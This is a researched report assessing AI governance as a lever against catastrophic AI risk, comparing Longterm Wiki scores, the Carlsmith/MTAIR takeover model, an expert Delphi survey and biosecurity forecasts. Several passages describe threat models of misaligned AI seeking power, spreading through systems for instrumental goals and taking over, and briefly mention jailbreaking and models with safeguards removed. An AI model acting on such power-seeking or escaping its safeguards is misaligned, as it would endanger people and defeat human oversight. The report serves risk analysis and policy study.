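# AI governance as a lever for reducing catastrophic risk: how changeable it is, which mechanisms are proposed and how well they work

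## What is meant by a lever, by changeability and by AI governance?

AI governance is the rules and oversight that outsiders impose on AI developers. It includes laws, technical standards, audits, legal liability and controls on the chips that AI runs on. *AI Governance*, a page in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, defines the term in much the same way and excludes AI companies' voluntary internal measures.

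A lever is something people can deliberately change in order to change an outcome. Possible levers for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe include the technical methods for keeping AI systems under control, the safety culture of AI companies, and the rules those companies operate under. Nobody has the money or staff to work on all of them at full strength, so researchers rank them. The AI Transition Model, a causal model on the same wiki, rates each factor from 0 to 100 for changeability, impact and uncertainty, and gives AI governance 55 for changeability. How useful that rating is depends on how "changeability" and "AI governance" are defined.

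### Three questions about any lever

Lead poisoning is the worked example in *Strategic Cause Selection*, where Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, explains how it picks its causes. Lead kills more than 1.5 million people a year, which is a fact about impact, meaning how much the outcome would change if the factor changed. There is also evidence of changeability, or how far deliberate effort could shift the factor. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, local authorities took action, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. Before 2024 the problem was also neglected, meaning that little effort was going into it. Philanthropists spent about $10–15 million a year on it, while malaria and tuberculosis, which do comparable damage, attracted about a hundred times more.

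Lead is unusual in doing well on all three questions. Ageing, for example, does not. It accounts for almost two thirds of global ill health, according to *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and only a tiny number of institutes study how to prevent its physical causes. But many scientists think ageing is very hard to do anything about.

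### The public-health grid

Health planners have a standard way of ranking causes by impact and changeability. It is part of the PRECEDE-PROCEED model, which Lawrence Green and Marshall Kreuter developed for designing health programmes. The PRO in PROCEED stands for policy, regulation and organisation. Planners start with the health outcome they want and work backwards to its causes, as the University of Waterloo's *The PRECEDE-PROCEED Model of Intervention Planning* explains.

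They must then cut down a long list of causes. *Health Program Planning, Implementation, and Evaluation* (Green, Gielen and colleagues, 2022) shows how, using the example of an invented town, Roseville, that wants to reduce heart disease. The planning team judges importance first. A cause is important if evidence clearly ties it to the disease and it is common in the town. High blood pressure multiplies the risk of coronary heart disease by 2.4, but the team leaves blood-pressure screening off its list because only 5% of adults have missed a recent check. It keeps teenage smoking on the list because 40% of older school students had used tobacco in the past month.

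Green and colleagues suggest that a behaviour is more changeable if it is recent, if it has no deep roots in culture or lifestyle, and if there is a good theoretical reason to expect change. Addictions and family routines are harder to change. The Roseville team agrees that teenage smoking and physical inactivity can change, but its members disagree about two eating habits. Community projects had shifted diets in some places, but reviews of the research had not established which interventions work best. The team puts its ratings into a grid.

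| | More important | Less important |
|---|---|---|
| **More changeable** | High priority (Roseville: teenage smoking, inactivity) | Low priority, except to demonstrate change for political purposes |
| **Less changeable** | Priority for new kinds of programme, with careful evaluation (Roseville: the two eating habits) | No programme |

*Core Processes*, a guide to planning behaviour change, defines changeability as the strength of the evidence that an intervention can change a factor. A factor may therefore score low because it is hard to change or because nobody has yet tried to change it. This ambiguity is serious for AI governance, where few laws are old enough for anyone to have studied their effects.

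A changeability rating also depends on who is trying to make the change. Nazaripanah, Nadrian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and strategy provision to promote the indicators of Integrated Geriatric Care*, had ten specialists and care providers sort the problems of a health centre in Yazd, Iran, by importance and changeability. The panel rated the staff's low awareness of older people's needs as important and changeable, and the shortage of geriatric specialists as important but hard to change. A single health centre can do little about such a shortage, though a national ministry might train more specialists. Similarly, a legislature can change AI law quickly if it has the votes, while a small charity can only try to persuade the legislature.

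The Yazd study also illustrates how a factor can change while people are trying to change it, even if their efforts contribute little. After four months of work on the changeable problems, the share of older people who received depression care had risen from 15.4% to 20.78%. But Nazaripanah and colleagues describe the rise as consistent with their forecast from earlier years' records, so it does little to show that the programme was the cause.

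Green and colleagues treat political will as essential when judging how changeable laws and institutions are. The Roseville team thinks shopkeepers could stop selling tobacco to minors, but only if the police check regularly, which the police agree to do if the city council does not cut their budget. Similarly, a mining town may be unable to remove the cause of its lung disease without losing the mine and its jobs. So a rule that looks changeable on paper may fail because there is too little money to enforce it, or because too many livelihoods depend on what it would forbid.

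### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, approached the same task from the donor's side. EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry on the movement's main discussion site, credits Holden Karnofsky with developing the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework around 2013, at the project that later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford gave it a mathematical form in 2014, which 80,000 Hours took up. The EA Forum entry defines the terms as follows:

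- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiply the three and the percentages cancel, which leaves the good done per extra person or dollar.

Suppose that curing a disease would save a million years of healthy life, that funders spend $10 million on it, and that doubling the money would solve a tenth of the problem. The extra $10 million would then save 100,000 years, at $100 each. If funders already spent $1 billion, and doubling that would also solve a tenth of the problem, each year saved would cost $10,000. The disease is equally bad in both cases, and doubling the money solves the same share of it, but an extra dollar does a hundredth as much good in the second.

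80,000 Hours converts these quantities into scores on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. A score of 8 for solvability, its word for tractability, means that doubling the effort would solve the whole problem, and a score of 4 means that it would solve 1%. The ratings in the AI Transition Model have no such unit. Longterm Wiki's *AI Transition Model Style Guide* describes changeability only as how modifiable a factor is, from 0 to 100, so a factor rated 60 is not necessarily twice as changeable as one rated 30.

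The formula can look more exact than it is. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, treats the three criteria as proxies for cost-effectiveness, to be used when a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone. Tractability is the least reliable of them because it requires a guess about the future, and Coefficient Giving now gives it somewhat less weight than it once did. The funder gives the example of the American campaign for more housebuilding, which it backed early, when such a cause can look hopeless, and which later won major reforms in New York and California.

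Neglectedness also depends on an assumption, that the first dollars do more good than later ones. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing it with a broader factor, which they call leverage, that also covers problems where returns stay constant or rise. Lawmaking may well be such a problem, since a bill doesn't pass until it has majority support. The scores also depend on how broadly the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours points out that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to score better than a broad one, so "AI governance" as a whole could score poorly even if it includes one very good law, or well even if it includes several useless ones.

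### How changeability differs from tractability

Changeability is a property of a factor: how far could effort shift it, whatever the shift then does? Tractability is a property of work on a problem: how much of the problem goes away for a given increase in effort? Effort has to shift the factor, and the shift has to reduce the problem, so for any one lever

tractability = (shift in the factor per unit of effort) × (share of the problem solved per unit of shift).

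Changeability affects how far governance shifts. The public-health grid uses "importance" for the share of the problem that each unit of shift solves, and the AI Transition Model calls this "impact". In the effective altruists' formula, "importance" instead means the value of solving the entire problem. For example, a legislature might find it easy to make AI companies publish their safety policies. If the companies then kept building models exactly as before, governance would have proved highly changeable, but work on it would have had no tractability as a way of reducing the risk.

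The other difference is cost, since a factor may be changeable only at enormous expense. Wolfensberger, Gendolla and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic method for developing tailored strategies for implementing point-of-care procalcitonin testing*, assess changeability and cost separately in their plan to introduce a quick test that helps doctors in Swiss practices decide on antibiotics. Participants vote on the importance and changeability of each obstacle, and experts and stakeholders later judge the affordability and cost-effectiveness of the remedies. Green and colleagues, by contrast, include the costs of change in their discussion of changeability. Someone who gives a high score for changeability may therefore already have cost in mind.

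### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, up to human extinction. Researchers' definitions vary. In the expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Losses that large can occur with few deaths, so the experts' probabilities cover some events much milder than a million deaths. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as examples, and treats existential risk, which threatens humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risk.

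AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse. Chin divides this route into a hazard (a model contains knowledge that helps with biological weapons), an event (someone uses that help to make and release one) and a consequence (large numbers of people die). The same knowledge is useful in medical research, which makes it awkward to remove. Cyberattacks on essential services are the other main form of misuse.

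Loss of control can happen without a malicious person. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes two ways it could happen. People might deliberately put a highly capable model in charge of a critical system, such as a power grid or nuclear command, and then lose control of that system. Or a model might spread through many systems by itself in pursuit of instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or access, which are useful for almost any further aim. Chin distinguishes between sudden and gradual loss of control.

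The third pathway is extreme concentration of power, in which a small group uses AI to gain control over a country or the world that nobody else can undo. Its place in the literature is less settled. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes power centralisation among its 24 risks. Chin's six categories do not list it separately, and neither do the three headings of the International AI Safety Report 2026, which IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* gives as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The omission matters especially for governance, because a government is the obvious body to make rules against bioweapons but may itself be the group gathering power.

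### Models, chips and the points where rules apply

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model stops being a frontier model as more capable ones appear, even though its abilities, including any dangerous ones, stay the same.

Training a model means adjusting a large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights, until it performs well. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model. IISD notes that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace.

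Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, and specialised chips supply most of it. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Ten thousand chips that each perform a million billion operations a second for a hundred days would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Because developers can calculate such a total in advance, lawmakers can write a compute threshold into a statute, which is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

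Regulation acts mainly on developers and can impose duties that begin before training, at release or after an accident. A transparency regime requires developers to publish or report their safety practices but does not set the level of safety. A licensing regime bars them from releasing a model, or even from building it, without official approval. Under liability rules, a court makes a developer pay for harm after it occurs, though the prospect of paying may encourage care beforehand. International agreements act on the governments that make these rules.

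Standards are shared technical descriptions of good practice, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities. They guide the people in a company who build and test models, mostly before release, but they aren't binding until a law or contract requires them. They can also be used in an external audit, in which an outside body checks a company's models or practices against them. A company's safety framework is its own published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. It remains an internal practice unless someone outside the company can enforce it.

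Compute governance acts on the firms that make, sell and rent out chips, and through them on developers. It applies earliest before and during training, when a developer has to bring thousands of chips together. Governments can restrict who may buy the chips, or make data-centre operators report very large training runs. These controls are less effective once a model is trained, because running one copy takes far less computing power than training did.

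## Where does the claim that AI governance is the most changeable high-impact lever come from?

The claim comes from the AI Transition Model on Longterm Wiki. AI governance has neither the highest changeability score nor the highest impact score in that model. It comes first under some reasonable definitions of "high impact" but not others. The scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because they may well be a language model's guesses.

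### How the model works

The model has three layers: root factors, scenarios and outcomes. Root factors, such as the quality of technical safety methods or the strength of competition between developers, make scenarios more or less likely, and the scenarios lead to better or worse outcomes for humanity. For example, if safety methods are poor, an AI system is more likely to seize power from people, which could end in human extinction.

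Longterm Wiki's *Parameter Table* lists 22 root factors in seven groups. AI Governance is in the Misalignment Potential group, with Technical AI Safety and Lab Safety Practices. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The other groups cover AI capabilities, who owns AI, what people use it for, the potential for misuse, how turbulent the transition is and how competently civilisation handles it. The table also lists nine scenarios, including two AI takeovers, one rapid and one gradual, and two human-caused catastrophes, one by a state and one by a rogue group. The other five are kinds of lock-in, in which some distribution of power or set of values becomes more or less permanent.

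Impact has two scores. Existential-risk impact concerns the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster. Trajectory impact, according to Longterm Wiki, concerns long-term welfare, so a factor could score highly by affecting who holds power for centuries, even if nobody dies. Catastrophic risk also includes disasters that humanity would survive, so neither score matches it exactly, but existential-risk impact is the closer match for anyone mainly worried about mass death.

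These are the scores for six of the factors. The last two columns show changeability multiplied by each kind of impact. Racing Intensity is the pressure on developers to outpace one another, and Recursive AI Capabilities is the use of AI to build better AI.

| Factor | Changeability | Existential-risk impact | Trajectory impact | Changeability × existential risk | Changeability × trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
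| AI Governance | 55 | 60 | 75 | 3,300 | 4,125 |
| Technical AI Safety | 45 | 85 | 70 | 3,825 | 3,150 |
| Lab Safety Practices | 65 | 50 | 45 | 3,250 | 2,925 |
| Racing Intensity | 50 | 65 | 50 | 3,250 | 2,500 |
| Biological Threat Exposure | 45 | 80 | 40 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| Recursive AI Capabilities | 35 | 85 | 90 | 2,975 | 3,150 |

### How the ranking depends on the definition of high impact

Lab Safety Practices has the highest changeability score of any root factor, 65, and AI Governance is second with 55. Lab practices score 50 for existential risk and governance scores 60, so governance is the most changeable high-impact factor only if the cutoff for high impact falls in the narrow range between those two scores.

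| Lowest existential-risk score that counts as high | Most changeable factor |
|---|---|
| 50 | Lab Safety Practices (65) |
| 55 or 60 | AI Governance (55) |
| 65 | Racing Intensity (50) |
| 70, 75 or 80 | Technical AI Safety and Biological Threat Exposure (45 each) |
| 85 | Technical AI Safety (45) |

Longterm Wiki's own high-impact filter keeps only factors that score above 70 on existential risk. Technical AI Safety, Biological Threat Exposure, Recursive AI Capabilities and Algorithms pass it, but AI Governance does not.

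The claim is better supported by the trajectory scores. Governance is the most changeable factor at any trajectory cutoff from 50 to 75. Among factors that score at least 70 on trajectory, the next most changeable is Technical AI Safety, which is ten points lower on changeability. Someone who cares mostly about the long-run shape of the world therefore has decent grounds for the claim, if they accept the scores.

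A cutoff treats a factor just above the line the same as one far above it. Multiplying changeability by impact avoids this and resembles the formula for tractability. By this measure, governance ranks first by a wide margin for trajectory but third for existential risk, behind technical safety and biological exposure and only just ahead of lab practices and racing.

Suppose governance is somewhat harder to change than its score of 55 implies, and 45 would be more accurate. That is a shift of two steps, since every score in the table is a multiple of five. Its product for existential risk would drop to 2,700, moving it from third place to sixth, behind even Recursive AI Capabilities. Racing Intensity would become the most changeable factor with an existential-risk score of 60 or more. On trajectory, governance would stay first with a product of 3,375, but it would tie with Technical AI Safety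 as the most changeable factor scoring 70 or more. Raising its changeability to 65 instead would bring its existential-risk product to 3,900 and put it first there too. An error of ten points either way seems quite possible for a judgement of this kind, so governance could rank anywhere from first to sixth on existential risk.

The scores have no unit, so it may be wrong to multiply them. If they were logarithmic, like those of 80,000 Hours, they should be added instead. Governance would then tie for fourth on existential risk with racing and lab practices, and would still be first on trajectory.

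AI Governance scores higher than Technical AI Safety on both changeability and trajectory, so any sensible way of combining those two scores ranks it higher. For existential risk, governance is easier to change but technical safety matters more, so their order depends on how much weight changeability and importance each get.

### How much the scores are worth

Language models wrote all of Longterm Wiki, with heavy use of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. A basic page costs about $3–6 to produce. The wiki's creator regards it as an experiment, somewhere between an official wiki and a personal project. It is meant to represent roughly the median view of longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. Uncited percentages and grades may well be guesses by Anthropic's model Claude, and the governance scores are uncited.

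So the score of 55 is probably a language model's impression of what longtermists tend to think. It has some value, because a model trained on a lot of the debate may reproduce the typical view fairly well, but it isn't an independent check on that view. The wiki's pages on these factors describe no method for arriving at a score and no panel of experts like the one the health centre in Yazd had.

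An earlier version of the governance page on Longterm Wiki gives a one-line reason for each score. The reason for the 55 is that "policy windows exist but institutional inertia creates friction". This is true, but it would fit a score of 40 or 70 just as well. The reason for the 60 for existential risk, that governance shapes the incentives and constraints of AI development, is equally general.

Longterm Wiki, which also grades its own pages, labels the table a draft and gives it a quality score of 24, with 3 for rigour. These low grades are weak evidence about whether the table's scores are reliable, because the page has only 28 words of text and loads the scores from a separate source. According to the automatic summary of the governance page, there is no content to evaluate, so whatever reviewed the page apparently never saw the scores.

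Longterm Wiki's page on AI Governance appears to contain an error that a careful human editor would probably have caught. In the list of scenarios that governance influences, the entry for AI takeover reads "increases", with a strong effect. Taken literally, this means better governance would make a takeover more likely. The entry most likely belongs to Misalignment Potential, the group that contains governance, since more misalignment would make a takeover more likely.

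The same list shows governance as having only a weak effect on human-caused catastrophe, which is also doubtful. Rules against releasing models that can help with biological weapons are a form of governance designed to prevent this kind of catastrophe. If the impact score leaves out most of their effect, 60 may be too low. The page is also out of date. Its two examples of governance are the EU AI Act and US Executive Order 14110, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

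Compute is the only root factor with no scores. This is a serious gap, because Compute would replace governance as the winner if it scored above 55 on changeability and at least 60 on existential risk. It is also unclear whether Compute should count as a rival, since chip controls are part of AI governance. All five lock-in scenarios lack scores too. Governance gets its most favourable score in the model, 75 on trajectory, because it shapes norms and the distribution of power. The lock-in scenarios are largely about those same things, so this score depends on the least developed part of the model.

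The model also has a second governance factor, *Governance (Civ. Competence)*, which covers how well a society's formal institutions can understand AI and respond to it through laws and regulation. Its changeability is much lower, at 35, because "institutional reforms take years". The distinction makes sense in principle, since a parliament can pass a good AI law without getting better at lawmaking. But according to the page, AI capabilities advance over months to years while institutions adapt over years to decades, and past delays in regulating transformative technologies lasted 15 to 70 years. If AI rules have to come from these institutions, it is not obvious why the rules should be 20 points easier to change. With a changeability of 35, AI Governance would rank eighth by the product for existential risk and seventh by the product for trajectory.

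Governance also overlaps with lab practices. *Lab Safety Practices* covers companies' safety frameworks and safety teams, their attempts to break their own models, and their decisions about release. A law that requires testing before release works by changing these practices. Some of governance's impact in the model must therefore come through lab practices, so ranking the two against each other is a bit like asking whether a speed limit or slower driving prevents more accidents.

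### What the Analytica model makes of governance

Beside its table, Longterm Wiki links to other frameworks that it presents as similar. One is *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which the wiki credits to Coefficient Giving. It actually comes from a project called Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR). The funder had asked AI safety researchers to review the report on which the model rests, Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

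The MTAIR team built its model in Analytica, a visual modelling program. The model calculates the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, or by another date the user has in mind. The user enters six probabilities. The first is the chance that it becomes feasible to build AI systems that can plan, understand their strategic situation and match or exceed human abilities. The second is the chance that people have strong incentives to build them, and the third is the chance that safe versions are much harder to build than versions that are useful on the surface but seek power. The last three are the chances that developers deploy dangerous systems that do great damage, that people fail to stop a complete takeover, and that the takeover destroys humanity's potential. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying all six gives the overall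 risk. Carlsmith's own answers give 5%, and the reviewers' median is 9.15%.

The model has no setting for governance, but rules could affect several of its steps. Liability might weaken the incentive to build dangerous systems, and licensing might stop a company from deploying one. Because the model multiplies the probabilities of the steps to get the total risk, a rule that cut the chance of deployment by a fifth would also cut the total by a fifth, from 9.15% to about 7.3%. Rules that cut two of the probabilities by a fifth each would cut it to about 5.9%. These figures describe impact more clearly than a score of 60 does. The model does not score changeability, which includes whether any legislature would pass such rules.

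These sums assume that catastrophe requires several things to happen. Nate Soares, a researcher who thinks advanced AI will be extremely difficult to align, instead assumes that survival requires many things to go right, because many developers are working towards powerful AI and any one of them could cause a disaster. Suppose that six things have to go right, each with an independent 90% chance. The chance of survival is then 0.9⁶, or about 53%, and a perfect law that made one of the six certain would raise it only to 59%. In Carlsmith's calculation, a perfect law that prevented one of the steps to catastrophe would remove the risk altogether.

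How much governance can achieve therefore depends heavily on whether Soares's or Carlsmith's picture is closer to the truth. The MTAIR team doesn't settle this. It points out that Soares's picture excludes the possibility of surviving by muddling through without a plan, which many experts consider realistic, but also that Carlsmith's may be too optimistic if there are many routes to disaster.

People's expectations about governance can also affect the numbers they enter. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* warns of "sleepwalk bias", the habit of predicting disaster as if nobody will respond to warnings. Someone who expects governments to act in time will enter a lower chance that a takeover succeeds than someone who expects no new laws, even if they agree on the technical questions. Subtracting the effect of future laws from the first person's estimate would then count those laws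 twice.

Experts disagree unusually widely in this field. One may give 15% and another 80% for the same event, so the MTAIR team fits a probability distribution to the reviewers' answers and carries it through the multiplication. As the spread around Carlsmith's six answers widens, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, but the average hardly changes. For example, if two independent probabilities are each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, their product is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 or 0.81. The median of these is 0.09, but the average is 0.25, the same as 0.5 × 0.5. The average is the right number for decisions about risk, so the fall in the median doesn't mean that greater uncertainty makes the world safer.

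Such a calculation can't be done with the AI Transition Model. AI Governance has an uncertainty score of 50 in the model, but that score isn't defined, so it can't be converted into a range around the 55.

The MTAIR team's enthusiasm for explicit models comes partly from a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had been deadlocked for decades. Once they had a model, they could argue about particular assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on the same plan, which California's legislature passed almost unanimously. With the AI Transition Model, someone who thinks governance deserves a 40 can dispute only the number, because it comes with no assumptions to challenge.

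### What a company's plan makes of governance

Clymer (2025), in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, does score interventions, though for a narrower purpose. The plan is for Magma, an imaginary AI company near the frontier whose only aim is to prevent takeovers by AI systems or people. Governance and communication is one of four ways Magma can reduce the danger from other developers. It includes setting a good example, publishing evidence of misaligned models, campaigning for regulation and agreeing with competitors on what would trigger a slowdown. The other three are keeping dangerous AI from spreading, sharing safety methods and helping to build defences.

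*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* ranks interventions by how much safety they add for the resources they need, how far other developers can use them and how much they benefit from an early start. The first criterion is close to tractability, but the paper doesn't score changeability separately. It ranks raising awareness of the risks first, followed by preparing to use AI systems for safety research and preparing extreme security. The shortlist includes asking the government for help with security but not campaigning for regulation in general.

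This is weak evidence against governance. Clymer describes the scores as weakly held and the post as an informal summary of a worldview. More importantly, the plan is for a company, which cannot pass laws, and it does not directly apply to governments or non-profits. A shortlist for a legislature would presumably look quite different.

Clymer comes closest to a view on changeability when discussing how fast Magma should move. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, written in early 2025, assumes that AI will be able to automate AI research within three years. Political will to coordinate is likely to be low at first, so if Magma slowed down alone, its competitors would probably keep going. Clymer expects political will to grow as AI becomes more dangerous, and regards a coordinated pause of more than about four months as the best outcome, if it is achievable. But the will to make strong security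 compulsory might emerge less than two years before AI is extremely dangerous, so the plan recommends research now into security measures that companies could add quickly.

If Clymer is right, governance is hard to change now and will become much easier to change later, when a new law has less time to take effect. A single score of 55 doesn't show this change over time. A funder might therefore reasonably pay people to draft and test rules years before a legislature wants them, even if lobbying for those rules today would achieve very little.

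## How much do experts expect governance to reduce the risk?

An impact score of 60 doesn't show how many catastrophes good rules would prevent. Several groups of researchers have instead asked experts for percentages. In the largest of these surveys, experts expected sensible action by companies and governments to cut the chance of catastrophe from the most serious AI risks by roughly 40–60%. But the researchers did not ask how much of that cut would come from governments, and forecasters in this field have been badly wrong on questions whose answers could be checked. The surveys are decent evidence that many experts think governance could matter a great deal, but they don't reliably show how much it would reduce the risk.

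### Two futures, with and without mitigations

That survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. It ran for three rounds from September to November 2025. It had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished every round. The survey covered 24 risks, and participants rated only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

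They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments take no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to deal with them. These are the average probabilities of catastrophe for five of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
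| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers what AI systems can do, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, whether the harm comes from a criminal, an accident or the system's own goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack. An AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon would belong under both headings, so adding the two falls together would be a mistake. The experts did not estimate the chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens.

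Taken at face value, the reductions are large. They correspond to the "share of the problem solved" in the formula for tractability, and a set of cheap measures that solved two fifths of a problem this serious would be very good value for money. Even with mitigations, though, five of the 24 risks still stay above 10%. Under many of the frameworks that engineers and regulators use for other hazards, a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable.

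Of the five risks, competitive dynamics, in which developers race and release unsafe systems, falls the most. That makes some sense, because a rule that binds every developer removes the disadvantage of being careful. Power centralisation falls the least. One participant called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", arguing that the organisations building AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits.

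### How far to trust the reductions

The researchers deliberately described the mitigations in a single sentence because they feared that details, such as a percentage of GDP to spend, would anchor answers to numbers that even experts can't interpret. But this means nobody knows what the experts had in mind. One may have pictured a licensing regime for every frontier model and another a few extra safety tests, and the averages combine their answers.

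The scenario also combines what companies and governments do, whereas AI governance covers only what outsiders impose. If half of the 9.5-point fall for dangerous capabilities came from steps that companies took voluntarily, governance would cut that risk by 22% rather than 44%. The answers don't show the real split. Many experts may not have had one in mind, since many proposed laws would require every company to do what the more careful ones already do.

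The participants did rate who was responsible for dealing with each risk, and put the developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies at the top. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's own summary, concludes that AI needs rules and people to enforce them, because a company that slows down for safety on its own loses ground to competitors. This is a good argument, but it is the researchers' own and not a finding about what works, since they didn't ask whether any particular measure would be effective. Their responsibility score combined how far a body ought to act with how far it is able to, so a high score for governments may partly come from people who think governments have a duty they will fail to meet. Indeed, the experts gave governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that do not keep up with AI, about a 14% chance of leading to catastrophe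 under business as usual.

The study can't establish why some risks fell by more percentage points than others. The experts may think dangerous capabilities and weapons are easier to reduce, or that work on them is already under way. Those risks also started higher, so they had further to fall. Comparing relative reductions partly accounts for the different starting points, since a risk of 20% and a risk of 10% can both halve.

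No risk dropped below 5%, even with mitigations. One of the risks is AI that works less well for some groups than for others, and it is hard to believe that this has a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2030. Some of that 5% probably comes from the format, because a person faced with five boxes tends to put a few percentage points in each. If this habit added four points to every answer, then without it the risk from dangerous capabilities would fall from 17.5% to 8%, a cut of 54% instead of 44%. So the estimates could overstate the risks and understate the proportion by which mitigations would reduce them.

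A different habit works in the opposite direction. People who have just estimated a risk without mitigations will almost always give a lower number when asked to estimate it with them. The estimates for all 24 risks did fall, by more than chance can explain, but we would expect this whether or not the experts had any insight into what mitigations achieve.

The probabilities themselves may be too high. The participants were volunteers rating their own specialities, and in earlier research specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher odds than good generalist forecasters did. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but these are lower partly because they count only disasters that kill about 800 million people. A 44% cut solves the same share of the problem whether the risk starts at 21.5% or 0.2%, but it prevents only about a hundredth as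 much harm if the risk starts at 0.2%. That matters to a funder choosing between AI governance and, for example, reducing lead poisoning.

### Safeguards against an AI-assisted epidemic

Experts are more likely to interpret a narrower question in the same way. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The 100,000-death threshold is a tenth of the million deaths that usually mark a catastrophe.

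The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. With safeguards, the latter estimate fell to 0.4%.

The 1.5% and 0.4% estimates belong to different scenarios, so the difference between them doesn't show the effect of safeguards, although the study's abstract gives these three numbers in a row. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the organisation behind the study, the 0.4% applies to a world in which AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The median expert put the risk in that world at 1.25% without safeguards. By these estimates, safeguards would remove about two thirds of the total risk and about nine tenths of the risk added by AI.

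That is a bigger effect than any in the Delphi study. The safeguards are specific enough to sort into company measures and government rules. One is protection against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training), which AI companies could adopt voluntarily. Another is keeping frontier models proprietary, with their weights unpublished, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes as a requirement. The last is a law in the major economies that requires companies selling synthetic DNA and similar molecules to check their customers and orders.

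Strictly speaking, the screening law isn't AI governance, because it applies to DNA suppliers rather than AI developers. It would also stop some attackers who had never used AI. The 0.4% figure combines the law's effect with that of the measures on AI models, so it doesn't measure how much the rules for AI developers contribute on their own. Someone who wants to prevent an AI-assisted epidemic might reasonably work on DNA screening first.

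### What happened when someone checked

Both studies depend on experts' ability to predict what AI will do and how dangerous that will be. Most of the biosecurity experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. But when Williams and her colleagues worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to run the comparison, they found that OpenAI's model o3 had already done so by April 2025.

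If the conditional forecast was right, the annual risk should have risen fivefold to 1.5% once AI passed the test. But a few months later, after AI had passed it, the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition now also included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. That figure comes from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, in which Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). The two forecasts came from different panels, so individual forecasters weren't necessarily inconsistent.

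The main purpose of this second survey was to compare forecasts with a real experiment. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet, and the others to also use several AI models from mid-2025, some of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. The three core tasks, all steps towards reconstructing a virus, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The table gives the share of novices who completed all three, with the median forecasts.

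| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

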